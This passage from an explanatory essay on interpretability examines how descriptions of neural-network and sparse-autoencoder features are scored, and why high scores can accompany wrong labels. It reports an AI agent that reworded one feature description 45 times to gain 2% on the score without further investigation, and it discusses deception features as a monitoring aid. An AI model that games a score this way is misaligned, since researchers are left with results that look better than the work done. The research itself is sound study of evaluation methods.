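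*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) shows a feature whose description, the verb "search" or its variants, received perfect scores. Yet one of the passages that activate the feature contains a "Search" on which it does not fire. This exception does not lower the description's score, because the feature fires elsewhere in the passage, so a judge that accepts the whole passage on seeing "search" is still correct.

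Tests also miss rare exceptions because they are small. If a description is wrong about one passage in 1,000, a test of 100 random passages has about a 90% chance of containing no exceptions. A test would need about 3,000 passages to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

A rule about when a feature fires may also miss how the passages differ between strong and weak firing. In a variant of intruder detection, Paulo and Belrose used five passages that all made the feature fire, four of them among its strongest and one among its weakest. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. So for many features, the passages that produce the weakest firing look noticeably different from those that produce the strongest, even if one phrase describes both.

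### What makes a rule right

A description that sorts the available data could still fall short in four ways. The table lists what a correct description would add, with a test for each requirement and an example of failure.

| Requirement | Test | Description that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It holds on inputs built to break it | Try hard negatives, which resemble firing inputs but leave the feature silent, and unusual inputs that should make it fire | "The word 'search'", if the feature ignores some uses of the word |
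| It matches the feature's effect on the output | Ablate or steer the feature | "Arabic script", if raising the feature doesn't make Arabic text more likely |
| It separates the feature from others | Check whether it fits similar features equally well | "Computer code", if hundreds of features fire on code |
| A reader can use it | Compare people's predictions with and without it | Ten pages of exceptions |

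Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a description in a similar way. A label based only on selected firing examples has weak support. Correct predictions on unseen firing and silent examples provide moderate support, and stronger support requires hard negatives, counterexamples and a comparison with similar features. The test inputs must also suit the claim. If an experimenter replaces "walked" with another past-tense verb, a feature for the past tense should keep firing, but a feature for the word "walked" need not.

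The requirements overlap. If a description were exact on every input, two features could share it only if they fired on the same inputs. In practice, many features share a label because it is too broad for any of them. A feature's effect on the output is more independent, because it depends on different weights from those that determine when the feature fires.

Whether a reader can use the description is a fact about people as well as about the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) measures it as a difference between two probabilities:

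usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The vision experiments fit this formula if reference images count as explanations. Photographs raised accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points when people chose between extreme images, but synthetic images raised it by only 8 points when people predicted the effect of covering part of an image. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on what the reader is trying to predict.

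### When two properties always occur together

A feature is hardest to describe correctly when two properties always occur together in the corpus. Suppose a feature fires on temperatures in a collection of recipes where every temperature is an oven setting and every oven setting is a temperature. The descriptions "temperatures" and "oven settings" then predict the same firings on every passage, so any score that depends only on those predictions will be the same for both, however many such recipes the researchers add.

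New inputs can separate them:

| Input | In the recipes? | "Temperatures" | "Oven settings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bake at 180 °C" | Yes | Fires | Fires |
| "Chop the onions" | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| "The lake was at 4 °C" | No | Fires | Silent |
| "Turn the oven to high" | No | Silent | Fires |

The last two rows have four possible results. If the feature fires only on the lake, "temperatures" is the better description, and if it fires only on "Turn the oven to high", "oven settings" is better. If it fires on both, it responds to either property, and if it fires on neither, it may fire only when both are present. Training on recipes alone did not favor any of the four, but the model's weights still produce a definite activation on each new input. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on features labelled as reasoning and deception.

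### Whether the frog's cell means "fly"

Philosophers have long discussed a biological version of this problem. A cell in the frog's eye fires at small dark moving things, most of which are insects in a pond. The question is whether the cell's firing means "fly" or only "small dark moving thing".

The example comes from Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They recorded signals from single fibres of the optic nerve while they used magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye. Fibres of one type, which they named net convexity detectors, behaved as follows:

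- They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across a colour photograph of grass and flowers.
- They gave no response when the whole photograph moved, with or without the object fixed to it.
- They gave no response when a large dark square entered edge first, but a good one when it entered corner first.
- They went on responding for a long time when a small object entered and then stopped.

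Lettvin and colleagues describe their method as finding the stimulus that causes the most activity, then finding which aspect of it matters when everything else varies. Researchers would separate ovens from temperatures the same way. Even "small dark moving thing" isn't quite right, since a sharply curved boundary, such as the corner of the square, can be enough.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers". In a 1964 study of rabbit eyes, Barlow, Hill and Levick largely agreed with Lettvin's ideas but did "not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014).

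"Fly" is plainly a worse predictor of firing than a list of triggers, because it implies that the cell should ignore a disc on a magnet. The argument for "fly" is that a list of triggers leaves no room for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. This is a mistake only if the person's mental state means "cat" rather than "cat or crumpled paper".

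The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If a dog and a blow to the head can both cause a mental state, a theory that derives meaning from causes has to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head" (*Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

In teleological theories, meaning depends on function, which is usually defined as what natural selection favoured the mechanism for doing. If frogs have these cells because the cells helped earlier frogs catch insects, then firing at a disc is an error.

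According to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to teleological theories is that they cannot identify one definite function. The frog's history has the same defect as the recipes, because insects and small dark moving things occurred together, so selection would have favoured the cell under either description. Defenders of these theories disagree about how to reply. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* considers similar neurons that might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, and observes that people are reluctant to accept that there is no answer.

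The same problem arises for neural networks, with training in place of natural selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of what a model represents must deal with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks whether language models represent causal facts about real things or only patterns in how words occur. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that the answer depends on a system's environment and social setting rather than on its computational details. If that is correct, researchers could know everything about a feature's activations and still not know whether it means "oven".

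They could still predict when the cell fires and what it does, which is most of what they want from a description. The label "fly" explains why the frog might have such a cell and which of its firings count as mistakes, but it is a poor guide to the next experiment.

### Whether a perfect rule leaves anything to know

A sceptic can go further and argue that, as far as triggers are concerned, there is no difference between a rule that always works and the right rule:

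1. Once training is over, a feature's activation depends only on the input.
2. A complete account of its triggers is therefore an account of which inputs make it fire.
3. A rule that is correct on every possible input provides that account.
4. Any two such rules predict exactly the same firings, so no fact about firing could make one of them right and the other wrong.

This argument is sound. Once researchers know how the feature responds to lakes, ovens and everything else, there is no further question about whether temperatures "really" trigger it. But it gives little support to the descriptions researchers actually have. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁵⁰ passages of 32 tokens, and a typical test uses a few hundred at most. A description with a perfect score may be wrong about an enormous number of passages it wasn't tested on.

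Another reply is that anyone with the model and its SAE already has a perfect rule, because they can compute the feature's activation on any input from the weights. They can still learn something about the feature's triggers by reading the label "idioms", so having a perfect rule leaves something to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression, meaning a shorter statement from which someone can recover or predict the data. They add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't generally help anyone understand it.

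The sceptic can rightly answer that this difference lies in the reader and not in the feature, but a description exists to inform a reader. Some exact rules also leave out structure that others show. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers counting any function of the input as a feature, but observes that "cat" and "car" seem to be features while a combination of the two seems to be a mixture. "Cats or cars" could be a perfectly accurate description of a neuron that responds to both, but a researcher would still want to know that the network treats them as separate concepts elsewhere.

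Two rules can also agree on every input but describe different processes. A person can check whether a whole number is even by looking at its last digit or by dividing it by two, and the answers will always match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Even if the sceptic replies that these steps are not triggers, they matter when someone changes the model. An edit that stops a network from reading last digits will break an even-number feature that depends on them but may not break one that doesn't, even though the same rule fitted both perfectly before the edit.

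The sceptic's conclusion doesn't extend to what a feature does. Even if we had an exact rule for when OpenAI's full-stop neuron fires, we couldn't tell from it how the neuron affects the output.

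## How a wrong description can score well and a right one badly

The feature in the earlier example fired on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", which was 30 of the word's 100 uses. The label "the word 'stop'" is wrong about the other 70, yet it can get a perfect simulation score. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a real feature of this kind, which fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and calls the result an "illusion" of interpretability. According to the paper, the problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because their features become sparser and more specific.

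### How a test misses the error

Suppose a simulation test uses ten fragments of 64 tokens, five from the feature's strongest firings and five chosen at random. Each strong fragment contains "don't stop" or "won't stop" once, and the feature's activation is 10 on "stop" and 0 on every other token. The judge, given the label "the word 'stop'", predicts 10 for every "stop" and 0 for everything else.

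| Text in the test | Wrong predictions on "stop" | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Five strong fragments and five random ones without "stop" | 0 of 5 | 1.00 |
| The same, but one random fragment contains an ordinary "stop" | 1 of 6 | 0.91 |
| The whole collection | 70 of 100 | 0.55 |

All three rows use the same label and the same feature. The error can show up only in the random fragments, because every strong fragment contains the full phrase.

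Huang and colleagues calculated how often random passages would catch such an error. In their example, a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If a share n of all passages contains "2001", the probability that at least one of five random passages contains it is

1 − (1 − n)⁵

which is about 5n when n is small. The table gives this probability for the five random passages of OpenAI's test, and for larger samples.

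| Share of passages with the misleading case | 5 random passages | 20 random passages | 100 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Even when a random passage contains the misleading case, one wrong prediction may barely lower the score, as with the single ordinary "stop" above.

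Huang and colleagues solve this by choosing test inputs based on the description instead of the corpus. For the label "years 2000 and 2001", half of the inputs would contain "2001", however rare it is in ordinary text, and the label's precision would be 50%.

### An audit of high-scoring descriptions

In 2023, Huang and colleagues applied this method to 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, sampled from about 1,700 whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. OpenAI had originally reported about 1,000 such neurons.

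To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that matched each description and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired on it. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text the neuron fired on and had GPT-3.5 decide whether that text matched the description. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. So the neurons stayed silent on about a third of the inputs that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions missed half of the firings. The F1 score combines the two measures:

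F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with neurons at random. The descriptions therefore contained real information about the neurons, but much less than scores above 0.8 suggest. These are some of the errors:

| Description | Neuron fires in | Neuron is silent on | Neuron also fires in |
|---|---|---|---|
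| "days of the week" | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday" | a sentence about Philadelphia |
| "years, specifically four-digit years" | "in Cuba in 1959" | "2003" | "revamp the website" |
| "color-related words" | "violet and pink" | "magenta" | "opened her own bakery" |
| "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" | "They blamed themselves" | "herself" | a sentence about a doorknob |

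The correlation between a description's F1 and its original simulation score was −0.1, so among the audited descriptions a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate description. This is weak evidence about the scale as a whole, because every description in the audit scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range. A description that scored 0.9 may still be much better than one that scored 0.1.

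Huang and colleagues set a somewhat harsh standard for recall by counting any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI's explainer was given only the passages where each neuron fired most strongly, so it had little basis for describing the weak firings.

Vague wording was another problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One refers to "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza ingredients or all Italian food. Another says "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test, but a judge has to choose one reading, and the score depends on which. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for descriptions than English. They also tested whether the neurons affected the output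 as their descriptions implied, and the descriptions did even worse on this test.

These results concern descriptions that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for a model that was already old. Descriptions have improved greatly since then, as the Goodfire study shows, but a bad description can still get a high simulation score. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using descriptions from an explainer that other researchers had trained on high-scoring examples. It measured purity, which is high when a neuron's strong activations occur only on text that fits the description. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity, and purity was lower among the top 10% by simulation score than in the sample as a whole.

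### What the strongest firings leave out

Descriptions based only on a feature's strongest firings tend to miss the weaker ones, as Paulo and colleagues found.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that neuron 136 in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the images that activate it most would call it a snow neuron.

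To measure how much such omissions matter, they also ablated each neuron in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, though each mattered more than seven times as much as a typical image. Even the top 10% of images accounted for only 31%.

This seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that the neurons of a Qwen language model have most of their influence at extreme activations, but the two studies used different networks and measurements. Oikarinen and Weng added up the sizes of the changes on individual images, whether ablation made the prediction better or worse. Many small changes in both directions can add up to a large total and still leave the average loss almost unchanged. Weak activations may therefore matter a great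 deal for particular inputs even if the network performs about as well without them.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted list of concepts. For neuron 136, a simplified version might be

predicted activation = 3 × P(snow) + 1 × P(dog)

where P(snow) is the probability that the image shows snow. The weights here are only illustrative, but they show how a description can cover weak firings and still say which concept produces the strong ones. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced neurons' real activations with predicted ones, their descriptions preserved the network's output more than three times as well as earlier kinds.

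### One neuron on four collections of text

Descriptions also depend on which texts researchers search for examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem with neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model. The Quora questions that activated the neuron most strongly asked about the meanings of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, while those from online novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

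Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four collections. For each of 25 neurons, they took the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most strongly, and two people noted any pattern the ten shared. Both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of ten random sentences. But the patterns changed from one collection to another, and the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

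Bolukbasi and colleagues saw the same thing with 33 randomly chosen directions that had nothing to do with the network's neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the directions' top sentences. A clear theme among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the direction for that theme, or uses it at all.

The explanation is partly geometric. BERT represents sentences with similar content by similar vectors, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction will therefore often come from one cluster and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between collections. Some clusters, such as Wikipedia's historical events and Quora's questions about song lyrics, are missing from the other collection.

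BERT is an old model, and Bolukbasi and colleagues represented each sentence by a single vector. SAE features in newer models may be more consistent, but they still depend on the choice of text. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features never fired in 10 million tokens of a web collection. In text closer to the SAE's training text, only 1% never fired. So the choice of text can determine whether a feature gets a description at all.

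The scores are unstable too. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 SAE features at a time in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how well the features kept their own scores:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

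Reliability is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time it is scored, and about 0 if one feature's scores vary as much as scores from different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. In each pair, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
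| Random choice of firing passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Scores can be unreliable across collections even when the test is sound, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped less than chance would predict. Redrawing passages from the same collection had a similar effect.

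Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four collections, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. A stable average for an SAE therefore doesn't mean that researchers can reliably pick out its best-described features.

The small samples probably made the results worse. Each collection contained 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, whereas Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire only about 32 times in the smaller sample, so a few unusual passages could change its score considerably.

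### Silent passages that are too easy to reject

A detection test can miss that a description is too broad if its silent passages are chosen at random. Suppose a test of the "stop" feature has 50 passages where the feature fires, all containing "don't stop" or "won't stop", and 50 random silent ones. A judge given the label "the word 'stop'" would predict firing on all of the first group and almost none of the second, and score close to 100%. If the silent passages were instead hard negatives, such as "the bus stop" and "stop the car", the judge would predict firing on all 100 and score 50%, the same as guessing.

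Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the difference on real features. They took 100 random features from an SAE on each of eight language models. One model described the features and another judged the descriptions, first against random passages on which the feature didn't fire, and then against harder ones on which it didn't fire but another feature with a similar direction did.

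Depending on the language model, the average AUROC (0.5 is chance) was between 0.72 and 0.83 with random passages and between 0.64 and 0.71 with hard negatives. The largest drop was for Gemma 2 9B, which fell from 0.83 to 0.68 and lost nearly half of its margin over chance. Exchanging the explainer and the judge gave similar results.

EleutherAI had seen a larger fall in 2024. When it took the silent examples from the passages that most strongly activated the ten most similar features, balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. Some of that fall may come from an error in the test. Similar features often fire on the same passages, and EleutherAI had not removed the overlaps, so a judge could be marked wrong for correctly predicting that the feature would fire.

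Delisle and Tan's result avoids that problem because they used only passages on which the feature did not fire. It shows that typical descriptions identify roughly the right subject but often can't separate a feature from its neighbours. This matters most when the neighbours have different implications. The description "deception" might separate a feature's passages from recipes and football reports, but not from passages about fiction, secrecy or honest mistakes.

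### When experts score worse than automatic labels

A careful description can also score badly. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne inspected the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, together with descriptions from EleutherAI's Delphi library. They required a description to cover most of a feature's firings, stay short, hold up on edge cases, have clear limits, and state any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 failed:

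- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the inputs of features that were better explained by their effect on the output.
- Three were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word list of days and times for what Parkhamchuk and Payne summarised as "temporal information in formal event announcements".
- Two were false. One described "short substrings" when the feature fires on tokens ending in "u".

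Interpretability researchers wrote their own descriptions of 27 features. They could look at weak as well as strong firings, try out new text and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judged their descriptions and Delphi's. The experts' descriptions averaged 58% on detection and 59% on fuzzing, while Delphi's averaged 85% and 79%. On all the scores combined, the experts did best on only one feature.

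Delphi's description of one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert found that the feature fires on "so" in "so far", on "so" or "thus" in related phrases such as "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This fuller description scored 59%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne offer two explanations for results like these. The first is that the scores are faulty. Weak firings make up more than 98% of a feature's activations and look much messier than the strong ones. A description that covers the weak ones needs qualifications, which the judge may apply badly. The second is that an SAE may divide one concept among several features or combine unrelated concepts in one, so no short description can be both accurate and easy to use.

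The "so far" case is strong evidence of a faulty judge. Both descriptions cover every passage containing "so far", so a competent judge would accept those passages under either one. The expert's description could score lower than Delphi's only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" but where the feature doesn't fire, and these phrases are too rare in random text to account for a 38-point gap.

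Another feature shows that the test can also underrate a description of a feature's effect. The expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This description scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. To use the expert's description, the judge would have to work out what Gemma was about to predict in each passage. The score mostly measures whether the judge can do that, and it doesn't measure whether the expert identified the feature's effect.

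How diffuse a feature is also seems to affect the score. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the 27 features by how much of their activation fell on a single token. The best available descriptions averaged 92% for the five most concentrated features and 77% for the five most diffuse. The experts' descriptions of those diffuse features averaged only 60%. A better judge might raise these figures, but every kind of description did worse on the diffuse features.

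Both explanations can be true, and the study is too small to show how much each contributes. It covers 27 features from one layer of one model, with one judge. The evidence that the experts' descriptions were more accurate also comes mainly from the researchers' own inspection, using criteria they chose. Still, the results show that a low detection score doesn't make a description wrong.

The scores also influenced the descriptions from Parkhamchuk and Payne's own AI agent, which had tools for writing test sentences, looking for counterexamples and steering the model. On one feature, the agent tested four theories, then reworded its description 45 times for a 2% higher score without investigating further. It rarely used steering, because knowing a feature's effects didn't improve the score. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a description and kept the highest-scoring one did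 better than both the agent and Delphi.

### Better tests and better descriptions

Hard negatives, passages where similar features fire but this one doesn't, are the most direct way to catch descriptions that are too broad. They expose the error in "the word 'stop'", and they take little more work to collect than random passages if researchers have already recorded those features' activations. But they don't correct the description, and they don't help when the judge misapplies a good one. They also miss errors that don't show up in passages from similar features. For the Goodfire descriptions, testingthewaters suggests also trying more unusual text, such as gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

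An explainer can use counterexamples to revise its description. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also uses a simple method called Neuron to Graph, which takes a passage that makes the feature fire and finds the shortest ending of it that still makes the feature fire. If "don't stop" is enough in "please don't stop" but "stop" alone is not, the method would keep "don't", which OpenAI's kind of test overlooks. It then combines the results into patterns of words with gaps. These patterns are exact and take little compute, but they cannot express a theme such as "idioms".

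AI agents can look for counterexamples to plain-language descriptions of features. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that forms several explanations of a feature and tests them. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent works similarly, and it corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature's firing to the word "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns about television.

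On average, though, the agent scored slightly lower than Delphi, with 81% on detection. It sometimes found the right description and then replaced it with a worse one. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times Paulo and colleagues' estimate for a single automatic description. At those prices, researchers could afford to investigate a few important features this way, but not a dictionary of millions.

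Sensitivity tests check whether a feature keeps firing on new text that resembles its known examples. They would detect the "stop" error, because a model asked for more sentences with "stop" would write many on which the feature does not fire. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite work by Tian and colleagues, who found that most features that seem interpretable have poor sensitivity. The descriptions may leave out a condition, or the features may fire erratically on very similar texts, in which case a better description would not help much.

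FADE, the framework of Puri and colleagues, combines several tests because each one misses something:

- **Clarity** measures whether passages written from the description activate the feature more strongly than random passages do. If p is the probability that a written passage gets the higher activation, clarity is |2p − 1|.
- **Responsiveness** makes the same comparison between existing passages that fit the description and ones that don't.
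- **Purity** measures whether the strongest activations occur only on passages that fit.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether steering the feature makes the model write more about the subject of the description.

One example is a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having some experience under one's belt, but is labeled "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the passages that activate the feature contain "belt". Clarity is low because a model that reads the label will write about other belts. Judged by only the first two measures, the label would look correct.

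FADE also shows which changes to the explainer help. On SAE features for Gemma 2 2B, replacing a very small explainer with GPT-4o raised average clarity from 0.39 to 0.61. Showing the explainer 50 passages instead of five raised it only from 0.56 to 0.60. Larger dictionaries were harder to describe, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had warned. For descriptions published on Neuronpedia, clarity fell from 0.43 in an SAE with about 16,000 features to 0.29 in one with about 65,000. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions scored higher, at 0.57 and 0.46. However, they had used FADE's results to refine the explainer's instructions, which gave their descriptions an advantage on those measures.

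FADE has some of the problems it is meant to detect. A language model writes the test passages and rates the existing ones, so its errors affect the results. Purity also depends heavily on which passages are sampled. When van der Ben and colleagues tested this kind of score, the random choice of passages accounted for more than 60% of its variation in both of their models. They recommend repeating an evaluation with different samples before treating a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs.

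People can also act as the judge. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer with feedback from the feature's real activations, then tests its descriptions on human readers. Three people each read descriptions of 50 features and chose which of two texts strongly activated each feature. They averaged 43.7 correct choices out of 50 (87%), compared with 31.7 using descriptions from another method, Activation Oracles. Guessing would average 25. If Parkhamchuk and Payne ran this test on their 27 features, they could find out whether people can use the experts' qualifications that confused Claude Haiku 4.5.

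## Tests of features labelled as reasoning and deception

Features labelled "reasoning" or "deception" would be more useful to supervisors than one labelled "belt", because they might help supervisors tell whether a model is really working through a problem or notice when it lies. These labels are also easy to get wrong, because reasoning and deception usually come with typical wording. Testing whether a feature responds to the behaviour or only to the wording requires inputs built to separate the two.

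### Picking reasoning features by contrast

Researchers often look for reasoning features by running a model on text that contains step-by-step reasoning and on text that doesn't, then picking the features that fire more on the reasoning text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features chosen this way.

Their reasoning text was either 1,000 worked solutions to hard maths problems or 1,000 step-by-step answers to general questions, all written by language models. The other text was 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large and varied public collection. They cut each text to at most 64 tokens, took a feature's highest activation in each, and calculated Cohen's d:

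d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

Ma and colleagues chose the 100 features with the highest d as candidates in each of 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the reasoning text or the ranking method.

The candidates detected reasoning text only moderately well. In the 14 main configurations, their average d was between about 0.7 and 1.0, which by convention is a medium to large difference. When Ma and colleagues instead ranked the features of one model, Gemma 3 4B, by AUROC, the top 100 averaged only 0.67, where chance is 0.5. Which features were chosen also depended on the kind of reasoning. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features chosen with maths solutions were also chosen with general questions, although a feature for reasoning in general should appear in both lists.

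Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

Selection by contrast tests only the first.

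### Inserting a few tokens

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate feature fired most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. The simplest method put three tokens at the start of a passage. Other methods scattered the tokens, replaced words with them, or inserted sequences of two or three tokens. For each feature, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and kept the method with the largest effect.

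In the main configurations, inserted tokens raised the activations of 45% to 90% of the candidates. In the other eight, the range was 43% to 96%. These figures include small effects, and a d of 0.2 means that the average rose by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Averaged over the 14 main configurations, the results were:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 44% |
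| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

A few tokens had a medium or large effect on just over half of the candidate features. The effect varied greatly between models, and in Gemma 2 2B it was large for only one or two features in 100.

Ma and colleagues also compare activations on the altered passages with those on real reasoning in one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B with maths solutions. The candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary passages, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so inserting about three tokens closed 94% of the gap. But a few features with very high activations probably dominate these means. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the insertion closed only about a third of the gap between medians.

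### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Some candidates barely responded to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of them per configuration to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to show that each one was not a reasoning feature:

1. Gemini read the feature's strongest tokens and passages, with the activations marked, and proposed a pattern that the feature might respond to.
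2. It wrote passages that had the pattern but no reasoning. A passage counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
3. It paraphrased the strongest reasoning passages, keeping their content and changing their wording. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.
4. It repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three successes of each kind, and then classified the feature.

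Gemini generated the hypothesis that feature 4010 of Gemma 3 4B fires on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", whatever comes next. The passages that activate the feature most strongly work through small sums about marbles, cookies and stamps, so a label such as "planning a calculation" would also seem reasonable.

| Text | Contains reasoning? | Feature 4010 |
|---|---|---|
| "First, I need to", followed by working out how many marbles Olivia has | Yes | Fires |
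| "First, I need to wipe the table" | No | Fires about as strongly |
| "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", followed by the same sum | Yes | Silent |

Ma and colleagues put 248 features from the main configurations through this procedure. Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. The other configurations produced no genuine reasoning features either.

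### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn "First, I need to" and not the reasoning that follows. They model the activation vector on reasoning text as

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is a fixed direction for a cue that appears in most reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector g represents everything else about the reasoning, and it varies from passage to passage, evenly over many directions.

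An SAE's training penalises the total of its feature activations. If its dictionary contains exactly the right directions, the best activation for each feature is the true amount in that direction minus a fixed threshold t, or zero if the amount is smaller than t. The cue puts a large amount in one direction, so its activation stays above zero. The varied part is divided into many small amounts, most of which become zero.

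For example, let a and b both be 1 and let t be 0.3. The SAE records the cue at 0.7 in every passage, which keeps 49% of its squared length. How much of the varied part survives depends on how many directions share it:

| Directions sharing the varied part | Typical amount in each | Squared length that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.04% |

The theorem gives a general limit. With n directions and u = t√n / b, the surviving share is at most

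√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

The proof assumes that the cue is the only stable part of the signal. If a model used one direction whenever it checked its own work, an SAE could learn that direction as easily as one for the word "wait". The theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that has no direction of its own, but it isn't evidence that reasoning lacks one. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

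### Whether the criteria are too strict

Some of Gemini's counterexamples depend on a narrow idea of reasoning. One passage counted as non-reasoning describes someone deciding whether car tyres are properly inflated, partly by looking up the recommended pressure. Most people would call that practical reasoning. Another feature fires on text that states a goal and the steps needed to reach it, such as explaining how a model captions images or crossing a mountain pass. "Planning" might be a fair label for it, even though the feature fails the test.

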